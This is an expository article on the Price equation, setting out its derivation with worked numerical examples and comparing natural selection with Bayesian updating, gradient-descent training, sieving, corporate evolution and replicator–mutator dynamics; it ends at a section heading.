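# The Price equation as a general description of selection, Bayesian updating and gradient learning

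## What the Price equation says

The Price equation is a formula for the change in an average. It applies to any collection whose members hold shares of a whole, such as the types of organism in a population or the hypotheses among which a statistician divides her belief. Each member has a number, and the average of these numbers can change because the members' shares change or because the numbers themselves do. The equation puts the effect of changing shares in one term and everything else in a second, and the two terms add up exactly to the total change.

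George Price (1922–1975), a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published the equation in a two-page note, *Selection and Covariance* (1970). He intended it as a first step toward a mathematical theory of selection that would apply in every field. Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, has written about the equation since the 1990s and made his broadest claim for it in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025).

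Frank claims that natural selection, Bayesian updating (revising probabilities in light of data) and the training of neural networks are special cases of one process. The three are loosely alike, since repeated correction fits organisms to their surroundings, beliefs to the evidence, and a network's outputs to the examples in its training data. It is harder to say in what exact sense they do the same thing, and what follows if they do.

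Frank suggests that methods from computing could help explain evolutionary dynamics. Conversely, *Direct From Darwin* (2026) derives optimizers, the update rules that train neural networks, from evolutionary theory. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts the standard training procedure as a form of selection on a network's parameters, though it notes the objection that the variation in such training is not fully random. How much weight these claims deserve depends partly on the assumptions behind the Price equation, and its derivation is short enough to check by hand.

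### The quantities

Suppose a population contains several types, numbered i = 1, 2 and so on. The frequency of a type, qᵢ, is its share of the population, and the frequencies add up to 1. A trait is any property that one can express as a number, and zᵢ is its value for type i: a height, a running speed, or simply 1 for having some gene and 0 for lacking it. The average trait value weights each type by its share:

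z̄ = Σ qᵢzᵢ

A prime marks the same quantity one step later, so type i then has share q′ᵢ and trait value z′ᵢ. Here q′ᵢ is the fraction of the later population that descends from type i, whether or not those descendants resemble type i, and z′ᵢ is their average trait value. If tall parents have short children, the children still count under the tall parents' index. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, explains this easily missed convention carefully.

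Fitness in everyday biology is something like a count of surviving offspring. The Price equation needs only relative fitness, the factor by which a type's share grows or shrinks in one step:

wᵢ = q′ᵢ / qᵢ

A type with a relative fitness of 1.5 ends the step with 1.5 times its original share, and a type with 0.5 ends with half its original share. The average of w, weighted by the original shares, is always 1, because Σ qᵢwᵢ = Σ q′ᵢ and the later shares add up to 1.

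The last ingredient is covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − E(w)E(z)

Here E is the population average, weighted by the original shares. The covariance is positive when types with high trait values tend to have high fitness, and negative when they tend to have low fitness.

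### The derivation

The change in the average is the later average minus the earlier one:

Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Both the shares and the values differ between these two sums. To pull the two kinds of difference apart, insert a halfway point that has the new shares but the old values, Σ q′ᵢzᵢ. Adding it and subtracting it again leaves the total alone:

Δz̄ = (Σ q′ᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ) + (Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ q′ᵢzᵢ)

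In the first bracket only the shares change, and in the second only the values. Writing Δqᵢ for q′ᵢ − qᵢ and Δzᵢ for z′ᵢ − zᵢ, and using a dot for "multiply matching entries and add them up", this becomes

Δz̄ = Δq·z + q′·Δz

That is already the Price equation. The more familiar version gives the two sums their statistical names. Since q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ, the change in a type's share is qᵢ(wᵢ − 1), and the first sum is therefore E(wz) − E(z). Relative fitness averages 1, so one may write E(z) as E(w)E(z), and what results is the covariance of w and z. In the second sum, putting qᵢwᵢ in place of q′ᵢ gives the average of w times Δz. Hence

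Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is the selection term. The other is the transmission term, a name that comes from biology, where offspring may differ from their parents. (Many books use unscaled fitness and write w̄Δz̄ on the left, with w̄ the average fitness. It is the same equation multiplied through by w̄.)

The Price equation first calculates how the change in shares would have changed the average if every value had stayed the same, then adds the changes in value, each weighted by the new share. This split uses new shares with old values as its halfway point. Using old shares with new values instead would be equally valid algebraically, but would divide the same total change differently. Frank grants that other separations are possible, but finds it hard to think of one that would describe selection better at this level of generality.

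### Two types, worked through

For example, a population might have two types at equal frequency, the first with trait value 0 and the second with trait value 1, so the average is 0.5. Each member of the first type leaves one offspring, and each member of the second leaves three.

Average fitness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Dividing by it gives relative fitnesses of 0.5 and 1.5, and the shares move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75). If offspring have exactly their parents' trait values, the selection term is the whole story:

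Δq·z = (−0.25 × 0) + (0.25 × 1) = 0.25

The covariance form gives the same number. The average of wz is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the product of the averages is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The difference is 0.25, so the average trait value rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Now let the offspring of the second type lose 0.2 in trait value, so that they have 0.8 where their parents had 1. The shares are as before, and so is the selection term. The transmission term is

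E(wΔz) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.15

and the total change is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. A direct count agrees: the new average is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, against 0.5 at the start. No one in the new population has a trait value of 1 any more, yet the second type's later share is still 0.75, because shares follow descent. With the other halfway point, old shares and new values, the split would have been 0.20 and −0.10. The total is still 0.10, but anyone who quotes "the part due to selection" has to use one convention throughout.

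The weights matter in the second generation. Suppose trait values pass on unchanged and the two types again leave one and three offspring. Average fitness is now 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5, since the fitter type makes up more of the population. The relative fitnesses fall to 0.4 and 1.2, the shares become 0.1 and 0.9, and the selection term is 0.15. The unweighted average of 1 and 3 would still be 2, and dividing by it would give shares that add up to more than 1.

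### What the derivation assumes

The Price equation assumes nothing about the process it describes. The algebra does not involve genes, reproduction, competition or improvement. Frank states explicitly that the derivation assumes nothing about what the values are or how they change, only that w describes the actual changes in share. The equation also requires a link from each later member to an earlier one, so that later shares can be traced back to earlier members.

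Price intended the equation to be this general from the start. His 1970 note is mostly about gene frequencies, but it includes a non-biological example that involves no reproduction. Suppose that students' chances of passing a course vary with their IQ. If the course leaves IQs unchanged, the selection term gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who finish. If IQs change during the course, the second term accounts for that change. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, adds that the two collections can equally be populations in two different places rather than at two different times.

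The same generality limits what the equation can show. The worked example calculated the shares from the fitnesses, but one can also calculate the fitnesses from the shares. If the shares go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75), the relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. Calculated this way, w describes what happened, so no outcome could conflict with it. Had the shares gone to (0.6, 0.4), the relative fitnesses would have been 1.2 and 0.8, and the equation would still have held. Gardner therefore treats the equation as a definition of selection and transmission, not as a prediction of what a population will do. A prediction needs a further ingredient, such as the assumption that the two types continue to leave one and three offspring, which was used above for the second generation.

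The covariance also does not distinguish a trait that raises fitness from one that is merely correlated with something that does. If the second type left more offspring only because it lived on richer soil, the selection term would still be 0.25. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the two terms measure causes only if one adds substantive causal assumptions. For some purposes, the association alone is enough. For example, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to a late stage in the training of large language models to track traits that the training reward does not target but that undergo selection anyway.

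Selection can change a population even when the covariance is zero, because the Price equation describes changes only in the average of the chosen trait. Suppose three types have equal shares and trait values 0, 1 and 2, and the middle type leaves twice as many offspring as each of the others. The shares become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, but the average stays at 1 and the selection term is zero. If z is instead the squared distance from 1, the three values are 1, 0 and 1, their average falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the selection term is −1/6.

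### The same numbers as beliefs

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probability that someone gives to each hypothesis before seeing the data, and ends with a posterior, the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a given hypothesis is true. Bayes's rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the average likelihood, so that the posteriors add up to 1.

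Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 60% of the time, and the two hypotheses are equally probable at first. If the coin is flipped once and comes up heads, the likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.6, and their average is 0.4. Dividing each likelihood by this average gives 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying these by the prior probability of 0.5 gives posterior probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75.

| In the population | In the inference | First | Second |
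|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency before, q | Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative fitness, w | Likelihood ÷ average likelihood | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Frequency after, q′ | Posterior | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Trait value, z | Label of the hypothesis | 0 | 1 |

With the hypotheses labelled 0 and 1, the average of z is the probability of the second hypothesis, which rises by 0.25. The transmission term is zero because the toss changes the probabilities of the hypotheses but leaves the hypotheses themselves unchanged.

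This is the simplest case of Frank's claim, and here the claim holds exactly. Bayes's rule and one round of selection with perfect inheritance are the same arithmetic, with the scaled likelihood in place of relative fitness. Frank uses this match to recover standard measures of how far a posterior has moved from its prior. The Bayesian case also has a little more content than the bare identity, because the likelihoods come from the hypotheses and the data before anyone calculates the posterior. This makes w an input to the calculation, not just a record of its result.

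### A single adjustable number

Neural networks fit the Price equation less neatly. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a score for how badly the network's outputs match the desired ones. The gradient gives how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then calculates the gradient again.

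An example with one parameter, θ, starting at 0.5, shows the resemblance. The loss is (1 − θ)², which is lowest at θ = 1. At θ = 0.5 the slope of the loss is −1, so the slope of performance, which is the negative of the loss, is +1. With a step size of 0.25, θ increases by 0.25 × 1, from 0.5 to 0.75.

Price showed in 1970 that the selection term can be written in a similar way, as the slope of the best-fitting straight line of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. The product is correct even if the line fits the individual points poorly. In the population of two types, relative fitness rises from 0.5 to 1.5 as the trait goes from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1. The variance is 0.25, and the product is again 0.25. In both cases the movement is a slope times a scale, but the numbers match only because of the chosen step size.

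The scale in the population is the variance among types, without which there is no selection, whereas the scale in the training run is a setting that an engineer picked. The training run also has only one θ. If that θ is entered into the Price equation as a population of one, its share is 1 before and after, its relative fitness is 1, and the covariance is zero, so the entire movement of 0.25 falls in the transmission term. Frank's force–metric–bias law treats variance as one possible scale among many, so it covers single lists of parameters as well as population averages. On a literal reading of the Price equation, gradient descent on one network involves no selection, and any reading on which it does has to introduce a population.

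## Deciding what counts as a population and as fitness

Anyone who uses the Price equation has to decide what the members of the population are, what links each later member to an earlier one, how much weight each member has, and which property to average. In biology the answers are often obvious: organisms, parentage, head counts, and a trait such as height. With crystals, firms or hypotheses, the analyst has to choose, and different choices can give different amounts of selection for the same events.

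### Price's general theory of selection

Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, notes that Robertson in 1966 and Li in 1967 had independently found the covariance part of the Price equation. Price added the transmission term, which makes the equation exact. His follow-up, *Extension of Covariance Selection Mathematics* (1972), defines measures of the intensity of selection and separates selection within groups from selection between them.

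Price set out the general theory in a manuscript of about 1971, which was found among his papers after he died and published as *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995). *The Nature of Selection* lists cases from well outside genetics. Impure, irregular crystals dissolve in a solution while pure ones grow. Teeth, stones and pottery last longer in the ground than most other remains, so archaeologists find a disproportionate number of them. Languages gain and lose words, firms rise and fall, and scientists keep some hypotheses and drop others. Price counted trial-and-error learning as selection too. Researchers in each field had their own way of treating these cases, and nobody had worked out a mathematics for all of them.

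Price thought selection lacked a clear definition, and he took communication theory as his model for supplying one. Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory depended on a definition of information that Ralph Hartley had given in 1928. Hartley ignored what messages mean and measured only what matters for designing a communication system. Price likewise wanted a definition of selection that ignored preferences and decisions. Under this definition, a shopper picking out good apples and a frost killing weak seedlings both count as selection, because it covers only the change from one collection to another, not the cause of the change.

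The definition relates two sets, one before selection and one after. Each member of the earlier set has exactly one counterpart in the later set, though that counterpart may be empty. A non-empty counterpart may consist of the same material as the earlier member, descend from it, contain copies of it, or have "some other special close relation" to it. A process that produces the later set is selection with respect to a property if the amounts in that set depend non-randomly on the earlier values of the property.

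Price's simplest model is a row of flasks that hold solutions of different strengths, each with a beaker beside it. Someone pours a fraction of each solution into its beaker. If they pour a larger fraction of the strong solutions than of the weak ones, the combined contents of the beakers will be stronger than a mixture of all the original solutions. Nothing reproduces in this model, and the beakers can't hold more solution in total than the flasks did at the start.

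Price's definition of selection can use either the amount or the fraction poured from each flask, but only the fraction corresponds to fitness in the Price equation. Suppose one flask holds 100 grams of a weak solution, another holds 300 grams of a strong one, and half of each is poured into beakers. The amounts poured, 50 and 150 grams, rise with concentration. But each solution's share of the total is unchanged, so both relative fitnesses are 1 and the average concentration stays the same.

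Price conceded that his definition was broad, whereas Hartley's had been precise. He answered that Hartley and Shannon had defined information through acts of selection, such as picking one symbol from all those available, so selection has to be the wider concept. He left the theory itself to others. He wanted, for instance, a general equation for the balance between selection and variation. Selection uses up variation, so prolonged selection needs a source of new variation, but when selection is weak, that source breaks down existing order. He also asked whether all kinds of variation are interchangeable as raw material for selection. In 1995, Frank thought the Price equation was the closest anyone had come to a general theory, though he also called it a mathematical tautology, and whether a tautology can explain anything is a separate dispute.

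### Linking later members to earlier ones

The one-to-one rule takes some ingenuity to apply. If a shopper picks seven apples out of twelve, the five rejected apples have no obvious counterparts, so Price gives each an empty package. This keeps the rejected apples in the calculation with a fitness of 0. Without them there would be no selection to measure, because the seven chosen apples all have the same fitness.

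Sexual reproduction creates a different difficulty, because each offspring has two parents. Price handles this in his example, a flock of six fowl, by counting copies of a gene. The six parents carry 12 copies at one position on the chromosomes, 7 of them type G. The eggs and sperm that go on to form offspring carry 18 copies, 9 of them type G, so the frequency of G falls from 0.58 to 0.50. Fertilization regroups the copies into nine embryos without changing their number. Two embryos then die before hatching, which lowers the frequency by a further 0.07. Price treats the production of eggs and sperm as one act of selection and survival to hatching as another, each with a one-to-one link, so the regrouping in between does not enter the calculation.

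### A sieve, by weight and by number

Suppose a pile of sand contains 800 grains that are 1 mm across and 100 grains that are 2 mm across. A 2 mm grain has eight times the volume of a 1 mm grain, so the two sizes have equal total weight. A worn sieve lets through three quarters of the small grains and one quarter of the large ones. The grains do not break, so the transmission term is zero.

| | By weight | By number |
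|---|---|---|
| Shares before (1 mm, 2 mm) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.889, 0.111 |
| Shares after | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.96, 0.04 |
| Relative fitness | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.08, 0.36 |
| Average size before | 1.5 mm | 1.111 mm |
| Average size after | 1.25 mm | 1.04 mm |
| Selection term | −0.25 mm | −0.071 mm |

When fitness is measured by weight, sieving gives the small and large grains the same relative fitnesses as the types that left three and one offspring, respectively. But the grains leave no offspring, and their relative fitnesses come entirely from losses.

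The selection term is about three and a half times as large when grains are weighted by their weight as when they are counted equally, although the grains and the sieve are the same. Both figures are correct. A builder who buys sand by the kilogram would want the first, and someone who counts grains under a microscope would want the second. Comparing two sieves makes sense only if both figures use the same weighting.

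We can also choose the property z freely. Price imagines a prospector who picks rock samples for their visible gold, in a region where silver tends to occur with gold. The amount of either metal can serve as z, and the selection term will be positive for both.

### Fitness read off the outcome

Price's definition, unlike the equation, requires the relation to be non-random. He remarks that a shopper who bought "selected eggs" would object on learning that someone had selected them at random.

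Adding numbers to another of his examples, taking one book from a bookcase, shows the problem. Suppose the bookcase holds 20 books with an average interest rating of 5, and a reader takes one rated 9. That book's share goes from 1/20 to 1, so its relative fitness is 20, and every other book has a fitness of 0. The selection term is 9 − 5 = 4, whether she compared all the books or picked one without looking. The book's high fitness cannot explain her choice, because it is calculated from that choice.

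One remedy is to use expected fitness, calculated before the event. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) discusses Samir Okasha's proposal to split each fitness into an expected value and a deviation from it. With a blind draw, every book has an expected relative fitness of 1, so the covariance of expected fitness with interest is zero and the whole change of 4 counts as chance.

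Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, doubts that this is enough, because an outcome can match the expected value by accident. Suppose a biologist expects fast runners to leave three offspring each because they escape predators. They do leave three, but in a year when no predators came, so their speed was not the cause. He would rather ask whether differences in the trait helped to cause the differences in reproduction. He admits that this test is cruder than a split into numbers, but he thinks it captures what separates selection from accident.

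### Newcomers without ancestors

The Price equation in its usual form also needs every later member to have an ancestor in the earlier population. Suppose the two original individuals, with trait values 0 and 1, leave one and three offspring as before, and a fifth individual with trait value 0 arrives from elsewhere. The offspring of the original two make up 0.2 and 0.6 of the later population, so relative fitness averages 0.8, and the derivation fails at the step that assumes an average of 1. Adding an ancestor for the newcomer with an initial share of zero does not help, because its relative fitness would be 0.2 divided by 0. A statistician who thinks of a new hypothesis halfway through an inference has the same problem, since Bayes's rule cannot raise a prior of zero.

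Price (1970) allowed for an earlier population that leaves out some of the parents, but warned that the change in the average then needs a new interpretation. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, derive an equation that permits any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants and so covers migration. The idea is to count links from both ends. Let c be the number of descendants linked to an ancestor, and d the number of ancestors linked to a descendant, each divided by its own average. Then

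Δz̄ = Cov(c, z) + E(Δz) − Cov(d, z′)

The covariance of c with z is computed over the ancestors, and the covariance of d with z′ is computed over the descendants. The average of Δz is computed over the links between ancestors and descendants, so an ancestor with three descendants counts three times.

In the example, c is 0.5 and 1.5, so Cov(c, z) is 0.25, as before. No descendant differs from its ancestor, so E(Δz) is zero. Each of the four offspring has one link to an ancestor, and the newcomer has none. The average number of links is 0.8, so d is 1.25 for each offspring and 0 for the newcomer, and Cov(d, z′) is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. The total change is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, which matches the rise from 0.5 to 0.6. If every descendant has the same number of ancestors, d does not vary, so Cov(d, z′) is zero and the equation reduces to the ordinary Price equation.

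### Links that anyone could draw

Price allowed the link between the earlier and later sets to be very loose. In his example of Mussorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition*, the earlier set is the pictures at the exhibition of 1874, the later set is the music about each picture, and the amount is the number of bars. If one could rate the mood of each picture, one could measure how strongly Mussorgsky selected for mood. The example is odd but defensible, since Mussorgsky did write the music in response to the pictures.

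The algebra would work even if the earlier and later sets had no real connection. Someone could pair ten firms with ten rivers in alphabetical order, treat the rivers' lengths as the later amounts, and compute a selection term for profit. The equation would balance, but the result would mean nothing. Price's definition guards against this only by requiring a special close relation, and he does not define how close it must be. He also held that one can find his pattern in any case of selection, so failing to find it at first need not count against a claim that a process is selection. Anyone who makes such a claim should therefore state the link before calculating and justify it independently of the result.

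### Narrower definitions

Many biologists would deny that the sieve is a case of natural selection. The most often cited conditions for natural selection are those of the geneticist Richard Lewontin. His 1980 version, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, requires that the members of a species vary, that the variation is partly heritable, and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring. His 1970 version required fitness itself to be heritable, which is too strict. If tall parents have more children and the children are tall, average height rises even if all the children have equally large families.

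These conditions are supposed to be a recipe for change in any population that meets them. Godfrey-Smith shows that the recipe can fail, using an example of six asexual individuals, three of height 1 and three of height 2. Five of them have one offspring each, of their own height. The sixth has height 2 and seven offspring, four of height 2 and three of height 1. Taller individuals have more offspring on average, and their offspring are also taller on average, yet the average height is 1.5 in both generations. The Price equation gives a selection term of +0.25 and a transmission term of −0.25. These cancel because the tall parent with seven offspring passes on its height to only four of them.

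Godfrey-Smith therefore offers a summary of evolution by natural selection instead of a recipe for it. He describes it as change due to variation that offspring inherit and that causes different rates of reproduction. His 2009 book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, develops this approach and calls a collection that meets such conditions a Darwinian population. The summary excludes accidents and culling, in which some members die and none reproduce. He grants that this boundary is partly a decision, since a round of deaths is part of a longer process and no fact determines how short a part can be and still count as evolution by natural selection. He does not require variation to be random, though he thinks selection may explain less when it is not. On this view, the non-random variation in neural-network training, which *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* acknowledges as an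 objection, would not by itself rule out selection.

*The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) starts from Price's definition of selection and applies it to social change. But it distinguishes subset selection, which only picks out part of what already exists, from generative selection, which produces something new.

### Whether corporations evolve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, uses the Price equation in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) to argue for a narrow view of what counts as evolution. He accepts that corporations compete, sometimes create offshoots, and go bankrupt if they are incompetent. But he denies that they evolve in the strong sense that builds complex adaptations, because an offshoot resembles its parent company only loosely. Much of a company's character comes from its leading officers,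 who cannot be copied. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can take hundreds of generations to spread and still be there for later genes to build on.

Suppose each round of selection raises the average of a trait by 1, and offspring keep only half of their parents' distance from a fixed baseline. If the baseline and the starting average are both 0, the averages after successive rounds are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, approaching 1 but never reaching it. If offspring keep 99% of the distance, the average approaches 99. The selection term in the Price equation is 1 in every round in both cases, so a large selection term doesn't show that change is accumulating.

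Yudkowsky makes the same point with stars. Long-lived stars are more likely to be visible in the night sky, but they do not pass on their longevity to new stars, so we should not expect stars to contain complex structures that help them burn longer. He says complex adaptation requires entities that replicate, substantial variation in both their characteristics and their reproduction, a lasting correlation between the two, faithful inheritance over many generations, and frequent births. These conditions must persist through many rounds.

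Price's reason for a wider definition still stands, because requiring reproduction would exclude the crystals, the apples and Bayesian updating, which follows the same arithmetic. But under the wider definition, calling a process "selection" gives no grounds to expect complex design. A single round of selection can still have large effects, as one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects. If self-replicating machines have a circuit that stops them from multiplying, one inheritable fault in that circuit could be enough for the faulty machines to take over, without any new complexity.

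Another commenter points out that companies copy successful ideas from each other without companies reproducing. The population then consists of business practices instead of companies, and its members are linked by imitation. How far practices evolve would depend on how often and how faithfully companies copy them. In a further reply, a participant doubts that companies copy each other often, citing how few American companies had adopted statistical quality control after decades of efforts to introduce it.

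## Deciding what belongs to transmission

The transmission term in the Price equation is whatever change remains after someone has linked the later members to the earlier ones and calculated the selection term, so it needs no separate definition. Frank describes it as covering everything beyond selection, and his examples include lightning strikes and new sources of food. The term therefore includes more than transmission in the ordinary sense, and very different causes can give it the same value.

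### Transmission in evolution

In the first worked example, the second type's offspring each have a trait value 0.2 lower than their parents', and the transmission term is −0.15. If the trait is height, the difference could come from development, because the offspring had too little food while growing. Mutation could produce the same transmission term. Suppose four fifths of the offspring have their parents' value of 1, and one fifth carry a mutation that gives them a value of 0. Their average is 0.8, so the transmission term is again −0.15.

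Part of the parents' height may also come from something they cannot pass on, such as good soil. Breeders describe this case with the breeder's equation, R = Sh². The selection differential, S, is the average of the breeding parents minus the average of the whole population, and it equals the selection term. The heritability, h², is the fraction of that difference that reappears in the offspring as the response, R. If S is 0.25 and h² is 0.4, the response is 0.10, so the transmission term is −0.15. The first type's offspring now average 0.3 and the second type's average 0.7, so both are closer to 0.5 than their parents were.

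This loss disappears if we choose a different property as z. Breeders divide a trait into a part that offspring inherit and a remainder that they do not. If z is the heritable part, the selection term is 0.10 and the transmission term is zero for the same parents and offspring. The two calculations differ only in whether z includes the remainder. If it does, the failure to inherit it counts as a change in transmission.

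Whether biased inheritance counts as selection or transmission also depends on the choice of members. Suppose every parent carries one copy of a gene G and one copy of an alternative, and all parents have equally many offspring. If G gets into 60% of the eggs and sperm instead of the usual 50%, its frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the members of the population are the parents, there is no selection between them, so the whole increase of 0.1 is transmission. But if the members are gene copies, the copies of G have a relative fitness of 1.2 and the alternatives 0.8, so the whole increase is selection.

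Price separated selection between groups from selection within them by applying his equation at both levels. When the population consists of groups, change inside a group is part of the transmission term. Applying the equation to the group's members splits that change again into selection and transmission. Frank notes that one can repeat this for subgroups and for parts of individuals. Whether a change counts as transmission therefore depends on the level of analysis, so the level should be stated.

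The transmission term also leaves out changes in members that have no descendants. Frank imagines a population in which very sick individuals would pass on a strongly altered trait if they reproduced, but none do. The healthy ones pass the trait on unchanged, so E(wΔz) is zero. The alternative split, with old shares and new values, has as its second term the unweighted average E(Δz), in which the sick count as much as the healthy. Samir Okasha prefers this split because it keeps fitness out of the transmission term. Frank uses both, and finds the unweighted version easier when mutation pushes all types in one direction regardless of their fitness, because then he needs to know only about the mutations.

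### Fixed hypotheses and single networks

As in the coin example, Bayesian updating over a fixed list of hypotheses has a transmission term of zero, as long as z is a fixed property of each hypothesis.

Single-vector training is the opposite case, because in a population of one the whole step is transmission, whatever training rule produced it. A typical step might combine the gradient with momentum (a carry-over from earlier steps), a pull toward smaller parameter values and random noise, all of which go into the transmission term. That term therefore contains all of the improvement, whereas in the height examples transmission undid part of what selection had achieved.

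Frank divides such a step differently. His force–metric–bias law puts the gradient in the force term, which he derives from the covariance by shrinking a population to a point and replacing its variance with another scale. The bias term, which he derives from the transmission term, holds additions such as momentum. When a single network takes a gradient step, no shares change, so the step is not selection even though the gradient is in the force term. "Force" and "bias" therefore do not correspond to the selection and transmission terms of a population of one.

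### The same shift by reweighting and by moving

We cannot tell how much of a change is due to selection and how much to transmission just by comparing the population before and after a step. In the running example, the shares go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75) because each member of the first type leaves one offspring and each member of the second leaves three. Suppose instead that every member leaves one offspring, and half of the first type's offspring mutate into the second type. The shares again become (0.25, 0.75), but both relative fitnesses are 1, so the rise of 0.25 in the average is entirely due to transmission.

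The same ambiguity arises with a bell curve, or normal distribution. Suppose the values of a parameter θ form a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ², and one step later they form an identical curve with mean δ. One way to get from the first curve to the second is to leave every member where it is and multiply its share by the ratio of the new curve's height to the old one's:

w = exp(δθ/σ² − δ²/2σ²)

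This ratio averages 1, as relative fitness must, and its covariance with θ is δ. Members with values above δ/2 gain share and those below lose it. No member changes its value, so the shift is due entirely to selection. Leaving the shares alone and adding δ to every member's value produces the same shift. Then w is 1 for every member, the covariance is zero, and the shift is due entirely to transmission.

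For example, let σ be 0.5 and δ be 0.25, so that w = exp(θ − 0.125). A member at −0.5 ends with 0.54 times its original share, a member at 0.5 with 1.46 times, and a member at 1 with 2.40 times. The mean rises by 0.25, as it would if every member had moved up by 0.25.

Mixtures of the two are also possible. Reweighting could raise the mean to 0.5, and every member could then move back by 0.25. The selection term would be 0.5 and the transmission term −0.25. Any two numbers that add up to 0.25 correspond to some possible history, and only a record of which member came from which can show what happened. The distributions sometimes give a partial clue, because reweighting cannot create a value that no earlier member had. If someone in the later population is taller than anyone in the earlier one, either some values changed or a newcomer arrived. A perfect bell curve gives no such clue, since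 it already includes every value.

Beliefs can shift in both ways too. A navigator might be unsure of a ship's position, with a bell curve of probability over the possibilities. If she sights a landmark, some positions become more probable and others less, which is selection. If the ship then sails a quarter of a mile east, each possible position moves east with it, and that is transmission. (A real sighting would usually narrow the curve as well as shift it.)

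### Mutation and Bayes's rule

Mutation is an obstacle to describing evolution as Bayesian updating because it produces offspring of a different type from their parents, and Bayes's rule has no step that turns one hypothesis into another.

One way around the obstacle is to let the truth change between observations, as the ship's position does. A hidden Markov model, for example, describes a state that nobody can observe directly and that changes at random from one round to the next, with known probabilities. In each round, the statistician first applies Bayes's rule to the latest observation, then predicts the next round by spreading the probability of each state over the states it could turn into.

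Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, matches mutation to this prediction step. In the replicator equation, each type's share grows in proportion to its fitness relative to the average. The replicator–mutator equation adds mutation of fixed fractions of each type's offspring into other types. Akyıldız shows that the replicator–mutator equation is the same calculation as prediction in a hidden Markov model, with fitness as the likelihood and the mutation rates as the probabilities that the state changes.

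In the coin example, after one flip that comes up heads, the probabilities of the 20% coin and the 60% coin are 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose that before the next flip, someone secretly replaces a 60% coin with a 20% coin one time in five, and never does the reverse. For the next flip, the statistician then gives the 60% coin a probability of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the 20% coin. A population in which one fifth of the second type's offspring mutate into the first type ends up with the same shares. In both cases the selection term is 0.25 and the transmission term is −0.15.

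Akyıldız also derives a version in which mutation comes first, which corresponds to estimating the current state just after an observation. If the shares again start equal, mutation changes them to (0.6, 0.4), and selection then changes them to about (0.33, 0.67). Over many generations, the two versions describe the same cycle, with the shares recorded at different points.

But within one step, the order of events affects how the change is split between selection and transmission. Taken stage by stage, the mutation-first version has a transmission term of −0.10 followed by a selection term of 0.27. If we trace the final population directly back to the original types, the selection term is 0.22 and the transmission term is −0.06, because the mutants' low fitness now lowers the fitness assigned to the type that produced them. The total is 0.17 either way. When the order of events is known,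 applying the equation to each stage separately is clearer.

Pathiraja and Wacker (2024), in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, also match mutation to prediction, and extend the match to continuous traits and continuous time. They trace early versions of the idea to particle methods, which represent a belief by a set of sample points and update it through steps that resemble selection and mutation.

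Akyıldız presents the match as an extension of the Bayesian reading of evolution, but Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, cites it as evidence that the Bayesian reading breaks down. Each has a point, since no single application of Bayes's rule gives the replicator–mutator equation, but a Bayesian who expects the state to change between observations would update by exactly that equation.

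However, mutation rates need not match any real change in the environment. The statistician allows for a swap one time in five because someone swaps the coin that often, but offspring mutate whether or not the environment has changed. If nobody ever swapped the coin, a statistician who kept allowing for swaps would be using the wrong model and would never become certain. Similarly, with offspring numbers of one and three and the same mutation rate, the second type's share rises to 0.7 and stays there, whereas without mutation it would approach 1.

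Akyıldız thinks that evolution with mutation resembles tracking more than learning, by which he means fitting the parameters of a statistical model. In many hidden Markov models, the influence of past observations fades exponentially fast, so only recent conditions matter. Suppose the second type starts at 0.5 in one population and at 0.9 in another. After two generations with mutation, its shares are about 0.65 and 0.73, and they keep converging. Under selection alone, the odds of the second type against the first would go from 1:1 to 9:1 in one population and from 9:1 to 81:1 in the other, and the ninefold difference in the odds would never shrink. Akyıldız adds that mutation rates might themselves evolve to suit the environment, but he would still call that tracking.

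### Mutations as natural experiments

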